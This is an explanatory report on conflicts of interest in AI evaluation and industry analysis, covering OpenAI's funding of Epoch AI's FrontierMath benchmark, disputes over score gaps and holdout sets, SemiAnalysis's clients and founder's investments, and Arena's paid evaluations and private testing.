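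The contract allows Epoch AI to test any model on all of the problems and publish the results. This is the most valuable term for a measurement organization, because it prevents OpenAI from suppressing a low score. Within months, Epoch AI used this right to publish a score for o3 far below OpenAI's.

Epoch AI may not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Some secrecy is necessary because published problems tend to end up in training data, but this contract lets OpenAI, whose own models are tested, decide who may inspect the problems. OpenAI could refuse access to Anthropic if Anthropic suspected that the problems suited OpenAI's models, or to a second laboratory that a government wanted to repeat a result.

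Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It asked before the November launch but didn't receive permission until shortly before OpenAI announced o3 and its record result. Neither company has explained the delay, which may have been ordinary corporate slowness, but the clause let OpenAI decide when the disclosure could happen. An organization that accepts such a clause can't honestly promise transparency, because it needs its client's permission to keep that promise.

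Epoch AI was itself responsible for not telling all contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu's first explanation had put most of the blame on the contract, but Epoch AI conceded that the agreement allowed it to tell them this and that many did not know. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) says it had disclosed the OpenAI relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. A mathematician who thought the project was a nonprofit's own research had no reason to ask.

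### The critics' charges

The simplest complaint came from contributors, who weren't told they were writing problems for an AI developer. Some might have refused or asked for more money if they had known. Epoch AI accepted almost all of this criticism, and Besiroglu wrote that it should have "pushed harder" for the right to tell them. A two-sentence notice with the names of the benchmark's funder and owner, and what each could see, would have prevented most of the dispute.

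Critics also objected to OpenAI's exclusive access. Gary Marcus, a skeptic of the AI industry's claims, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and told Fortune that OpenAI should reveal how much of a competitive advantage it had received. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the arrangement had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models." Google and Anthropic had no access to the problems, so their scores were easier to believe than those of OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark.

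The most serious charge was that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the problems. Meyer asked the company whether it had, but had received no answer by January 21. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, then stated publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all." His denial covers more uses of the data than the verbal agreement, which covered only training, but fewer models, because it doesn't extend to the successors of o1 and o3.

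The distinction between training on a problem and being guided by it matters because a developer can gain from a test without training on it. It can run several versions of a model and publish only the best score, the kind of selection that Dave and colleagues simulated. If ten versions would each solve 25% of such problems in the long run, and luck on each problem is independent, the best score on 180 problems would be about 5 percentage points too high on average. That would matter when two companies' scores are close, but it could not turn a true score of 2% into 25%.

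One contributor to the benchmark thought OpenAI was probably improving its models against FrontierMath, at least indirectly. The contributor gave no evidence for this in their comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 post by an employee of the European AI Office, but the suspicion was reasonable. Epoch AI told prospective contributors to a later set of problems that OpenAI had access to the data "for evaluations," and a company that evaluates its models during development will find it hard to ignore the results when deciding what to try next.

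OpenAI had also trained the December version of o3 on part of another benchmark, ARC-AGI, which tests abstract reasoning. It told the benchmark's organizers that the training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Much of that dataset is public, so this broke no promise and is not evidence about FrontierMath. But it shows why a verbal assurance did not satisfy people who wanted to know exactly what the model had been trained on.

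### Why Epoch AI's score for o3 was lower

In early 2025, the two organizations' scores for OpenAI's models diverged widely.

| Model | Tester | FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | 25.2% |
| o3-mini (high), with a Python tool | OpenAI | 32% |
| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | 11% |
| o3, version released in April 2025 | Epoch AI | about 10% |

Epoch AI published the last of these on April 18, 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, treated the gap as a reason to examine AI companies' benchmark claims closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organize its work, or let the model do more computing while answering. It may also have tested a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had only 180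 and Epoch AI used 290.

The change in problem set cannot explain the whole gap for o3. A model that solves 10% of 290 problems solves about 29. Even if all 29 were among the 180 in the smaller set, it would score only 16% there.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it released in April was also a different model from the one it had demonstrated in December, and that users would get less computing per answer. Glazer added, in the discussion of *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini had each included two FrontierMath scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch AI's result for the released o3 was therefore close to OpenAI's own lower figure. OpenAI had advertised what the model could do with computing that ordinary users could not buy. This was misleading to anyone who expected the same performance, but it was not evidence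 of cheating.

The o3-mini results look more suspicious. FrontierMath's problems range from undergraduate level in Tier 1 to advanced graduate level in Tier 3. In OpenAI's test, o3-mini solved 28% of the Tier 3 problems, not far below its 32% overall. Epoch AI found that a version of the model did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers. Leaked answers would produce a flat profile like OpenAI's, because a memorized answer is as easy to recall for a hard problem as for an easy one. Longer reasoning could also produce it. Glazer had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and reported that it contained long back-and-forth arguments, corrected errors and backtracking. A model reciting memorized solutions would have less need for these, so his account favors longer reasoning as the explanation, at least for o3-mini.

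No one has shown that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath problems, but no one outside the company has been able to rule it out. The natural test was to run the December version of o3 on the finished holdout set, but Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published such a result, and OpenAI released a different model instead. The 25.2% score therefore remains OpenAI's own measurement. That is a minor flaw in a product launch, but a verification body could not rely on a figure that nobody can now reproduce.

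### Tier 4 and the new promises

OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set of 50 research-level problems, called Tier 4, before the January clarification. Epoch AI brought several dozen mathematicians together at a symposium in 2025 to finish it. Potential contributors could learn from the recruitment page that OpenAI was the funder and would have access to all the problems except a held-out group. They therefore had the main facts when deciding whether to take part, although the page did not specify who would own their work.

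Tier 4 also had a better holdout. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI keeps the questions and answers to the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private questions and 237 of the solutions. Epoch AI thus withholds solutions to 42% of the private problems in Tier 4, compared with 18% in the older tiers, and OpenAI can't practice on the withheld Tier 4 questions. The scandal presumably gave Epoch AI more leverage in negotiation, though the published terms don't show who proposed the change.

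In *What is Epoch?*, the organization promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to offer AI companies equitable access, either by publishing a benchmark or by selling access to any company. It also promised to inform all contributors and to name the funders whenever it released a benchmark. These commitments were specific enough to check later. However, they did not apply to the arrangement that had prompted them, and OpenAI kept its exclusive access to FrontierMath, including the forthcoming Tier 4.

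A paid test of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 shows how Epoch AI's practice had changed. Alongside the results, Epoch AI disclosed that xAI had paid for the evaluation and supplied computing credits, that no nondisclosure agreement applied, and that it published all results regardless of performance. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, so xAI's payment clearly had not secured a flattering score. Technical failures affected 8 of the 48 problems, and the score may have been too low as a result.

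Epoch AI was less thorough in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, an October 2025 analysis of which FrontierMath problems any model had ever solved. OpenAI had run its ChatGPT Agent 16 times, and Epoch AI had graded the answers. The article reports that the agent solved 14 problems that no other tested model had solved, and suggests that web search gave it an advantage. That is plausible, because none of the other models could search the web. But OpenAI's access to the solutions could also explain the result, and the article does not discuss this. If access made no difference, one would expect two or three of the 14 to be problems whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Epoch AI could easily have reported the actual number but did not.

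It did report such a comparison in 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro separately for exposed and held-out problems:

| Problems | Exposed to OpenAI | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The first difference is in the direction that leaked solutions would produce, and the second in the opposite direction. Neither is statistically significant, and holdout sets this small can reveal only a large advantage. Earlier results for GPT-5 Pro resemble the second row, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved over two runs were ones OpenAI had never seen. None of this suggests that OpenAI's Tier 4 scores depended on its access.

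### The 2026 audit

By 2026, errors in the problems had become a bigger threat to FrontierMath's scores than OpenAI's access. When Besiroglu and colleagues launched the benchmark, second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, Epoch AI still considered 10% a conservative estimate. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

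The final count was higher still. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 12 revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Together these make up 42% of the original 350 problems (43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4). Scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable.

The ban on sharing problems probably made the errors harder to find, since fewer outsiders could look for them. But Epoch AI would have kept most of the problems private even without the contract, and even the public ones received little scrutiny. The first published sample problem contained a faulty formula that apparently nobody reported for four months, until *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* did.

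The 2026 review was presumably the data audit that Epoch AI lists among OpenAI's commissions. If so, OpenAI paid to correct a test that it owned and that was used to evaluate its own models. Its interest was partly healthy, because errors in the answer key cause correct solutions to be marked wrong, and fixing them helps every strong model. The danger is selective correction, since OpenAI could see most of the official solutions and was better placed than its rivals to notice where its models were right and the key was wrong. Epoch AI reduced this danger by reviewing the whole benchmark and promising a thorough human check. An outsider would still want to know whether OpenAI had any say in which problems Epoch AI changed or removed.

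Epoch AI could still use the errors to test for leaked answers. A model that solves a problem itself will rarely reach the same wrong answer as a faulty key. If OpenAI's older models matched faulty keys more often on problems whose solutions the company had than on held-out problems, that would be strong evidence of leakage. Only errors in the answer keys would be useful for this test, and some of the errors were instead in the wording of the question or in the grading program.

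### The saturation of Tier 4

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the new model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score." The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 gave the figure as 97.6% and reported that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

Astra's score of 97.6% is hard to attribute to OpenAI's access. It corresponds to solving 40 of the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4. Epoch AI had originally withheld 20 problems from OpenAI and removed seven problems from the tier during the audit, so at least 13 of the withheld problems should remain. Since Astra missed only one problem in total, it solved at least 92% of the remaining withheld ones. This assumes that OpenAI did not gain access to them through the audit it paid for, which Epoch AI could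 easily confirm. The result is good evidence of Astra's ability on these problems, but it cannot validate the o3 score of December 2024, which came from a different model and an uncorrected test.

The Chinese version of OpenAI's launch page also quoted Greg Burnham of Epoch AI as saying that the model marked the end of one era and the beginning of another. OpenAI had bought two pieces of work from Epoch AI that year. Burnham may well have been right, and Epoch AI's promises do not forbid such remarks, but a measurement organization that wants to persuade skeptical governments would do better to stay out of its clients' advertising.

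### Which promises Epoch AI kept

Epoch AI appears to have kept its promise to inform contributors, at least for Tier 4, whose recruitment page named OpenAI and described its access. Epoch AI also said in January 2025 that it was contacting the original contributors individually to answer their concerns. Only those contributors could confirm whether it reached all of them.

Epoch AI has mostly kept its promise to publicly disclose sponsors and access, though the details are incomplete and spread across several pages. The benchmark's results pages carry a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access, and some people who reuse the data repeat it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), for example, includes the notice beside the chart. The page for the revised Tier 4 says that OpenAI has access to "a subset" but doesn't give its size, and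 mentions the corrections but not who paid for the audit. The conflict of interest statement attached to the 2024 announcement still calls the holdout version "upcoming," has a placeholder where its date should be, and does not cover Tier 4.

The holdout set came too late to test the claim that had made it necessary. Epoch AI eventually withheld 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3, slightly more than it had promised, and has published separate held-out scores for at least one OpenAI model. Publishing these scores for every new OpenAI model would be better, because readers could then look for a pattern across many small comparisons.

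Epoch AI has kept its promise on ownership. In July 2026, it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved math problems, each with a verifier program that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says the organization developed the collection independently and is its sole owner.

Equal access has been harder to achieve. Any party may buy the verifiers, as Epoch AI promised, but OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A buyer can presumably check as many attempts as it can afford, whereas Epoch AI's own tests give each model four attempts per problem. Epoch AI can't force Google or Anthropic to buy access, so the fair remedy would be to report separately any solution a company found with a purchased verifier. A newer benchmark largely avoids this difficulty. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 open problems associated with the mathematician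 Paul Erdős, which AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Because the problems were open when Epoch AI chose them, it had no answer key to sell or leak.

OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath is the hardest one for outsiders to check. Neither company has published a written version, and even a written one would be hard to enforce without access to OpenAI's training data. Whether OpenAI kept its word matters less now that its models solve Tier 4 problems it was never given, but the public still has only the company's assurance that it didn't train on the benchmark before the 25.2% score that started the dispute.

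## Checking what analysts and leaderboard firms sell, and to whom

A commercial research firm has customers instead of donors, and it rarely publishes their names. An investigator therefore has to start with what the firm sells and work out who buys it. Industry analysts earn most of their money from investors and technology companies that act on their estimates. Some firms that rank AI models also sell private tests to the developers they rank.

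### How chip analysts make money

SemiAnalysis is probably the best-known analyst of AI chips and data centers. Dylan Patel founded it in 2020, and it now counts more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), which draws on a profile in the technology publication The Information, put the firm's expected 2026 revenue above $100 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel joked about the $100 million figure without confirming it.

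The newsletter can supply only a small part of the $100 million. A full subscription costs $500 a year, so reaching that sum would take 200,000 paying readers, and most subscribers pay nothing. The larger sums come from institutions, which buy "industry models" (regularly updated databases and forecasts) and Core Research, a series of reports for stock market investors. They also hire the firm for consulting and technical due diligence, which means checking a company's technology before someone invests in it.

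SemiAnalysis lists its clients by type, including hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips), hedge funds, private equity funds and government agencies. Wallstreetcn names Nvidia as one client and notes that the companies SemiAnalysis writes about are often paying customers. Patel agrees and says every major company in the world pays for the firm's data and reports.

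These customers benefit from different findings. A chip company generally likes high forecasts of demand, while a hedge fund that has bet against chip shares would profit from a pessimistic report. A fund that trades on a private estimate mostly needs the estimate to be right. This variety makes SemiAnalysis somewhat less vulnerable to pressure from a single funder than Epoch AI, which has one dominant donor. But SemiAnalysis does not publish revenue by customer, so outsiders can't calculate how much it depends on any one of them, whereas they can calculate Epoch AI's dependence on its main donor from its published grants.

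### Why a verification body would want the data

Epoch AI's public record gives the location of only a small share of the world's AI chips, and SemiAnalysis sells much of the missing information. It offers estimates of how many chips each large buyer has installed and a data center model that covers more than 6,500 structures and over 200 companies. The model includes each structure's power draw, lease, and planned and operating capacity.

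The model also identifies the end customer for each megawatt. This would be valuable because one company may own a building, a second the chips in it, and a third the AI model trained on them. An agreement limiting training runs would have to cover the third company, which may not be identifiable from permits or satellite images.

Power data would allow a simple check on a state's declaration of its chips. If a state declared 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips at a site drawing 100 megawatts, that would be enough power for about twice as many, though other equipment in the building might account for the difference.

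Selling to investors gives SemiAnalysis a good reason to be accurate, at least about listed companies. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter, so clients soon find out if an estimate of its shipments was badly wrong. They have no similar way to check an estimate of chips that a government is hiding, so a good record of forecasting Nvidia's sales doesn't show that SemiAnalysis would find a secret data center.

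Selling the data also creates a problem for enforcement. A government agency or cloud company that planned to cheat could subscribe, see which of its own facilities the analysts had missed, and put undeclared chips there. A verification body could reduce this risk by commissioning a private search, but the other parties to the agreement would then have to trust evidence they could not see.

### The founder's investments and the Fluidstack lawsuits

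Patel owns shares in about 20 startups, according to Wallstreetcn. They include Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer, and Enfabrica, a chip startup that made a deal with Nvidia worth more than $900 million in September 2025. Nvidia was a client of Patel's firm, a subject of its research, and a party to a deal with a company in which Patel held shares. Readers of SemiAnalysis' work on Nvidia would have wanted to know about that connection, even though a favorable report would probably have had little effect on the deal's price.

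Patel's ties to Fluidstack, a British cloud startup, are now part of a legal dispute. Wallstreetcn reports that Patel set up a special purpose vehicle to raise funds for Fluidstack. Such a company pools several investors' money for a single investment. Patel fired an employee, Wei Zhou, in early 2026, and the two then sued each other.

Zhou alleges that Patel asked him to put internal information about Fluidstack into SemiAnalysis' research reports. According to his complaint, he feared that this might be illegal and lost his job because he refused. In his counterclaim, Patel alleges that he fired Zhou for rudeness to colleagues and other misconduct. Both sides declined to comment on the litigation.

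As far as the public record shows, no court has established either account. The suits were unresolved when Wallstreetcn described them in April 2026, and no ruling or settlement appears to have been reported since. An investigator should read the court docket before relying on either account, because a judge may have dismissed some claims or the parties may have settled quietly.

After the suits became public, several clients called SemiAnalysis to ask how it handled their information, according to an unnamed person cited by Wallstreetcn. The firm planned to commission an outside report on its data handling. The report could reassure a company that had shared its shipment figures, but it would not cover Patel's investments.

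Fluidstack has since become much more valuable. Martin (2026), in *Questa startup che aiuta Google a sfidare Nvidia ora vale 18 miliardi*, reported a valuation of $18 billion and described the company as central to Google's plan to challenge Nvidia. At that valuation, a 0.1% stake would be worth $18 million. The size of Patel's interest is not public, and the organizer of a special purpose vehicle may own only a small part of its holdings. Fluidstack also builds data centers for Anthropic, so its chips are among those that a verification body would most need to count.

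### The evidence on favoritism

SemiAnalysis rates cloud companies in a system called ClusterMAX, whose main tiers, from highest to lowest, are Platinum, Gold, Silver and Bronze. Fluidstack, a company Patel invested in, received Gold. Patel has pointed out that Prime Intellect, which he also invested in, received only Bronze. Prime Intellect's co-founder, Vincent Weisser, told The Information that he believes Patel can act "independently of his financial interests."

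The Bronze rating is evidence that SemiAnalysis doesn't automatically promote whatever Patel owns. Weisser had an obvious reason to complain and did not, although he may also want to stay on good terms with the firm that rates his company. But the Bronze rating doesn't show whether Fluidstack deserved its Gold. Patel may have had far more money at stake in Fluidstack, and a biased rater would be most tempted to help the larger investment. An outsider would need to repeat the tests on Fluidstack's machines to judge its rating.

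Patel has also criticized large companies that could have punished him for it. After he published a critical article on AMD's MI300X chip, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, arranged a 90-minute meeting with him within a day. Patel told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events for publishing material from an upcoming conference (*How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, 2026). In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised SemiAnalysis's work on stage, and several days later the firm published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips.

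These episodes make it unlikely that Nvidia or AMD can simply buy good coverage. They are weaker evidence of broader independence, because investors who value bad news about Nvidia also pay SemiAnalysis, so a report that offends one group of customers can please another. A report that hurt one of Patel's own private holdings and that no large group of clients wanted would be stronger evidence. The Bronze rating is the closest known example.

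### What the compliance policy covers

SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies* summarizes the firm's internal rules. As of June 2026, it listed these measures:

| Measure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| An outside compliance firm supports the program | The firm's name, and whether it can overrule Patel |
| Staff review a handbook and take training when they join and every year | The handbook's detailed rules |
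| SemiAnalysis monitors staff's personal accounts | Whether this includes private companies and special purpose vehicles |
| Staff face limits on trading hundreds of chip and AI securities, and others featured in planned or recent articles | Who can grant exceptions, and whether staff may keep what they already own |
| A qualified supervisory analyst reviews institutional research before publication | Who, if anyone, does this for the newsletter, which the rule excludes |
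| SemiAnalysis monitors client communications and keeps records | Who outside the firm can inspect the records |
| SemiAnalysis gives no investment advice, share ratings or target prices | How it handles conflicts in its ratings of cloud companies |

The trading limits are the most useful of these, because an analyst who knows that a damaging report is coming could otherwise sell the company's shares first. They also cover a list of hundreds of securities, rather than only the subject of each report. But the policy "restricts" trading, which may mean a ban or only a requirement to ask permission.

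Excluding the newsletter from review matters more to a verification body than to a hedge fund. The fund reads the institutional research, which a supervisory analyst has checked. Journalists, nonprofits and most governments read what SemiAnalysis publishes for everyone, and public debate about compliance is likely to draw on that version.

SemiAnalysis claims that its research practices are "up to FINRA standards." FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, oversees US brokerage firms. SemiAnalysis isn't a member, so FINRA doesn't inspect it or punish violations. The comparison is still useful because FINRA's Rule 2241 requires brokerages to disclose conflicts of interest in their research on listed shares, including whether the analyst has a financial interest in the company and whether the company was a client in the past year.

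The SemiAnalysis policy mentions neither kind of disclosure. It does not name clients, list Patel's private holdings, or explain when he must step aside from a report or rating. Under an equivalent of the FINRA rule, SemiAnalysis would have to tell readers of an article about Nvidia that Nvidia buys its research. If the rule also covered private companies, SemiAnalysis would have had to disclose Patel's interest next to Fluidstack's Gold rating.

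The gap is harder to close from inside SemiAnalysis because Patel founded it. A compliance officer can discipline a junior analyst who buys forbidden shares, but needs unusual authority to discipline the founder. An outside firm is more independent, although SemiAnalysis chooses and pays it.

### Moving from research into investment

SemiAnalysis has moved closer to managing money since it wrote that policy. In early June 2026, it predicted that production problems would delay co-packaged optics, a technology that builds light-based connections into chip packages, until 2028 or 2029. Shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States. At the end of the month, SemiAnalysis and the fund manager Tema launched an exchange-traded fund that invests in optics. Critics accused SemiAnalysis of being both player and referee, according to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026).

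SemiAnalysis very likely knew about the fund when it published the June report, because a new fund of this kind usually needs about 75 days between its US regulatory filing and its launch. The fund's first investors benefited from lower prices, and SemiAnalysis had a commercial interest in the fund's success, so readers of the report needed to know that the fund was coming. The order of events does not show that the forecast was wrong or that SemiAnalysis meant to push prices down. An honest forecast of a delay would have had the same effect.

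SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on July 29, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). It claimed two exemptions that private investment funds commonly use to avoid registering as investment companies. The name suggests that the firm or its owners run the fund, and the Sequoia interviewers had earlier mentioned rumors that Patel might start one. The notice does not reveal what the fund will buy. If it invests in chip or cloud startups, conflicts that now mostly come from Patel's personal portfolio would extend to the business itself.

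In September, SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm with about 260,000 newsletter subscribers. 董's *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini* reports that Patel and Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, confirmed the purchase to Bloomberg. Software shares had fallen sharply earlier in the year after Citrini published a report about AI destroying white-collar jobs. Van Geelen will remain Citrini's chief executive for now. He reportedly plans to start a new fund of his own, but declined to comment on it.

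Under SemiAnalysis' *Legal Notice* for ClusterMAX, anyone who wants to base a fund, index or derivative on the ratings must first get SemiAnalysis' permission. The notice also disclaims any "ownership, affiliation, sponsorship or endorsement" by the companies whose logos appear on the site. This disclaimer is about trademarks, not conflicts of interest, and has no bearing on whether Patel owns shares in a rated company.

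None of these ventures is improper in itself, and many financial firms combine research with investing. Brokerages do so under rules that require disclosure and separate analysts from dealmakers. A verification body that wanted SemiAnalysis' chip counts would need to ask for similar separation, because the firm can now profit from its influence on share prices as well as from its knowledge.

### InferenceX, a benchmark that runs on donated hardware

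InferenceX measures how fast and how cheaply different chips run AI models, a task called inference. SemiAnalysis runs it every day on leading models with downloadable weights, because new software can change a chip's performance within a week. Patel told Sequoia Capital that the benchmark was expanding to cover about 15 types of chip.

InferenceX's main result is a curve rather than a single score, because a chip can answer one user very quickly or serve many users more slowly. In Patel's made-up example, a chip that serves 100 users at 10 tokens (pieces of text) per second each produces 1,000 tokens per second in total. If it serves one user at 250 tokens per second, the total falls to 250. InferenceX tests many settings between these extremes and plots the best ones. This makes it harder for a company to compare its own chip at its best setting with a rival's at a poor one, which Patel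 considers a common trick.

Companies with a stake in the results supply the hardware. Patel said that CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI contributed computing power, and that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon collaborated on the tests. He valued the donated hardware at more than $50 million and expected the total to exceed $100 million once SemiAnalysis added Google's and Amazon's chips.

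The first figure, $50 million, is two and a half times what SemiAnalysis reportedly earned the year before. It overstates the annual benefit, since the machines last several years. Spread over five years, the hardware would be worth about $10 million a year, plus electricity and upkeep. SemiAnalysis might be able to afford that now, but it would be a large expense for a benchmark whose results it gives away.

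The cloud companies have a second reason to please SemiAnalysis, which also rates them in ClusterMAX. In the November 2025 edition, CoreWeave was the only Platinum provider, and Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft's Azure, Crusoe and Fluidstack received Gold. Five of these six companies also donated to InferenceX. This overlap is more likely to exist because well-run cloud companies are better able to lend machines for a demanding test than because donating improved their ratings. All five had already received Platinum or Gold in the first ClusterMAX edition in March 2025, about half a year before InferenceX launched, and Amazon and Google also contributed but received only Silver.

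SemiAnalysis publishes InferenceX's results, configurations and code, which is the benchmark's best defense against charges of favoritism. AMD's engineers can rerun a test they think is unfair and show where it went wrong. Someone would probably soon expose a false result for a common chip. But an outsider without the hardware would have to rent it, and some of the newest systems are hard to rent.

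Openness does less to protect the choices made before a test, such as which models to run, which chips to include and how much time engineers spend on each. Nvidia has more engineers to optimize its software than a small rival does, so even a test run entirely honestly may favor Nvidia. Cost comparisons also depend on the assumed price of buying and running each chip. SemiAnalysis takes these figures from its own cost model, which it sells.

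Nvidia scored highest on InferenceX before Huang spent five minutes on it in his March 2026 speech. By September, a Wallstreetcn headline reported SemiAnalysis' finding that Google's Ironwood chip beat Nvidia's B200 by up to 50% in performance per dollar. That finding is hard to reconcile with a bias toward Nvidia, but it is also good for Fluidstack, given its role in Google's strategy. When a firm's owner has many investments, almost any result will help one of them, so critics can find a motive for all of the firm's findings. Full disclosure would at least let readers see which results helped the owner's largest holdings.

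### Other sellers of chip estimates

A verification body could compare SemiAnalysis' figures with those of older market research firms. TrendForce, based in Taiwan, is best known for tracking memory prices and also forecasts shipments of AI servers. Omdia estimates how many chips individual companies buy. In late 2024, it estimated that Microsoft had bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year. IDC covers servers, chips and spending on AI infrastructure.

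All three sell subscriptions and custom research to the industry they measure, and none appears to publish a full client list. They differ in what outsiders can learn. Omdia belongs to Informa TechTarget, which is listed on the US stock market and must publish audited accounts. Those accounts show how much the group earns from broad lines of business, including marketing services for technology companies, but not what Nvidia or Microsoft paid for a particular report.

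IDC normally labels a white paper with its sponsor's name. SemiAnalysis could copy this good practice for commissioned work. The label does not cover ordinary subscriptions, so a reader of an unsponsored IDC forecast still can't tell which companies in it are large customers.

Ownership can matter as much as clients. In 2021, the investment firm Blackstone bought both IDC's parent company and QTS, a large data center operator, a connection that someone checking only IDC's customers would miss. An owner of data centers benefits when lenders and tenants expect strong demand. Blackstone has much larger concerns than IDC's forecasts, though, and there is no public sign that it has interfered with one.

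Any of these firms could provide a useful second opinion where Patel has a personal conflict, because it would have no reason to protect his investments. They would be less helpful against a bias the whole industry shares. If they all earn more when technology companies spend freely, their forecasts could be biased in the same direction. Counts of chips already shipped are safer than forecasts, since companies' later accounts can expose a mistake.

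### Arena's customers and investors

Firms that rank AI models face the same conflict more directly, because they have fewer potential customers. Arena's public leaderboard is free, and developers do not pay to appear on it. In September 2025, Arena began selling evaluations in which its users test models for a client. By December, the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $30 million a year.

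The developers that Arena ranks are likely buyers of this service, because they may want to know how people respond to a model before releasing it, and Arena can show the model to many users. If the model later does badly on the public leaderboard, its developer might stop buying from Arena. Users' votes determine the scores, so Arena can't directly raise a client's rank without falsifying data, but it decides which models to show, how often to show them, which votes to discard, and how many unreleased models a company may test.

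Some of Arena's investors also own parts of the companies it ranks. In January 2026, Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. The venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment office led the round, and Andreessen Horowitz and Lightspeed took part. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Lightspeed in Anthropic. An investor with shares in several rivals benefits if Arena keeps them all as customers, though it has no clear reason to favor one of them.

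### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how Arena's practices affected its rankings before the paid service began. It analyzed about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. The paper mainly criticized Arena for letting some developers privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best version's score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

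Arena's scores predict how often one model will beat another. If model A is rated d points above model B, the expected share of votes for A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64% of the time. To see how much private testing could matter, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 17 points apart, enough for several other models to rank between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart.

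Luck alone can produce only a modest gain if each version gets enough votes. If 27 identical models each received 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score would be about 13 points too high on average. A 13-point lead means winning 52% of votes instead of 50%.

Testing different versions can produce a much larger gain, since the developer learns what voters like. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when Arena added it. Users preferred the tuned model's answers, so its score was not a statistical accident, but the score misled people because they could not download that model.

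The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models to please Arena's users. In an experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a separate test built from Arena prompts. This relative gain of 112% is the paper's most widely repeated number.

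Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. Its objection to the 112% figure is fair, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so a gain there does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. Arena also argued that the researchers had undercounted models with downloadable weights, and that it did not treat one developer unfairly just because another chose to submit more models. It had publicly described its policy on private testing in 2024.

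The last argument is less convincing, because a policy can be open to everyone and still favor companies that can afford to build 27 versions of a model. Readers also couldn't see how many versions a company had tested before a score was published. Arena could have fixed much of this by printing that number next to the score, while still keeping unreleased models secret.

The paper also has a conflict of interest, because several of its main contributors worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models Arena ranks below those of larger rivals. They disclosed their employer, and researchers at universities and a nonprofit also contributed. The Meta figure and the test with identical models do not depend on trusting Cohere's motives. The conflict is a better reason for caution about the paper's judgments of what is fair, since Cohere would gain from tighter limits on private testing.

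### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI sells data that companies use to train AI models. It also runs leaderboards, many of them based on private questions it writes. Even before Meta bought a stake in it, Scale had a reason to please the developers it ranked, because they were also its main customers. It also had an incentive to write tests that favored models trained on the kind of data it sold.

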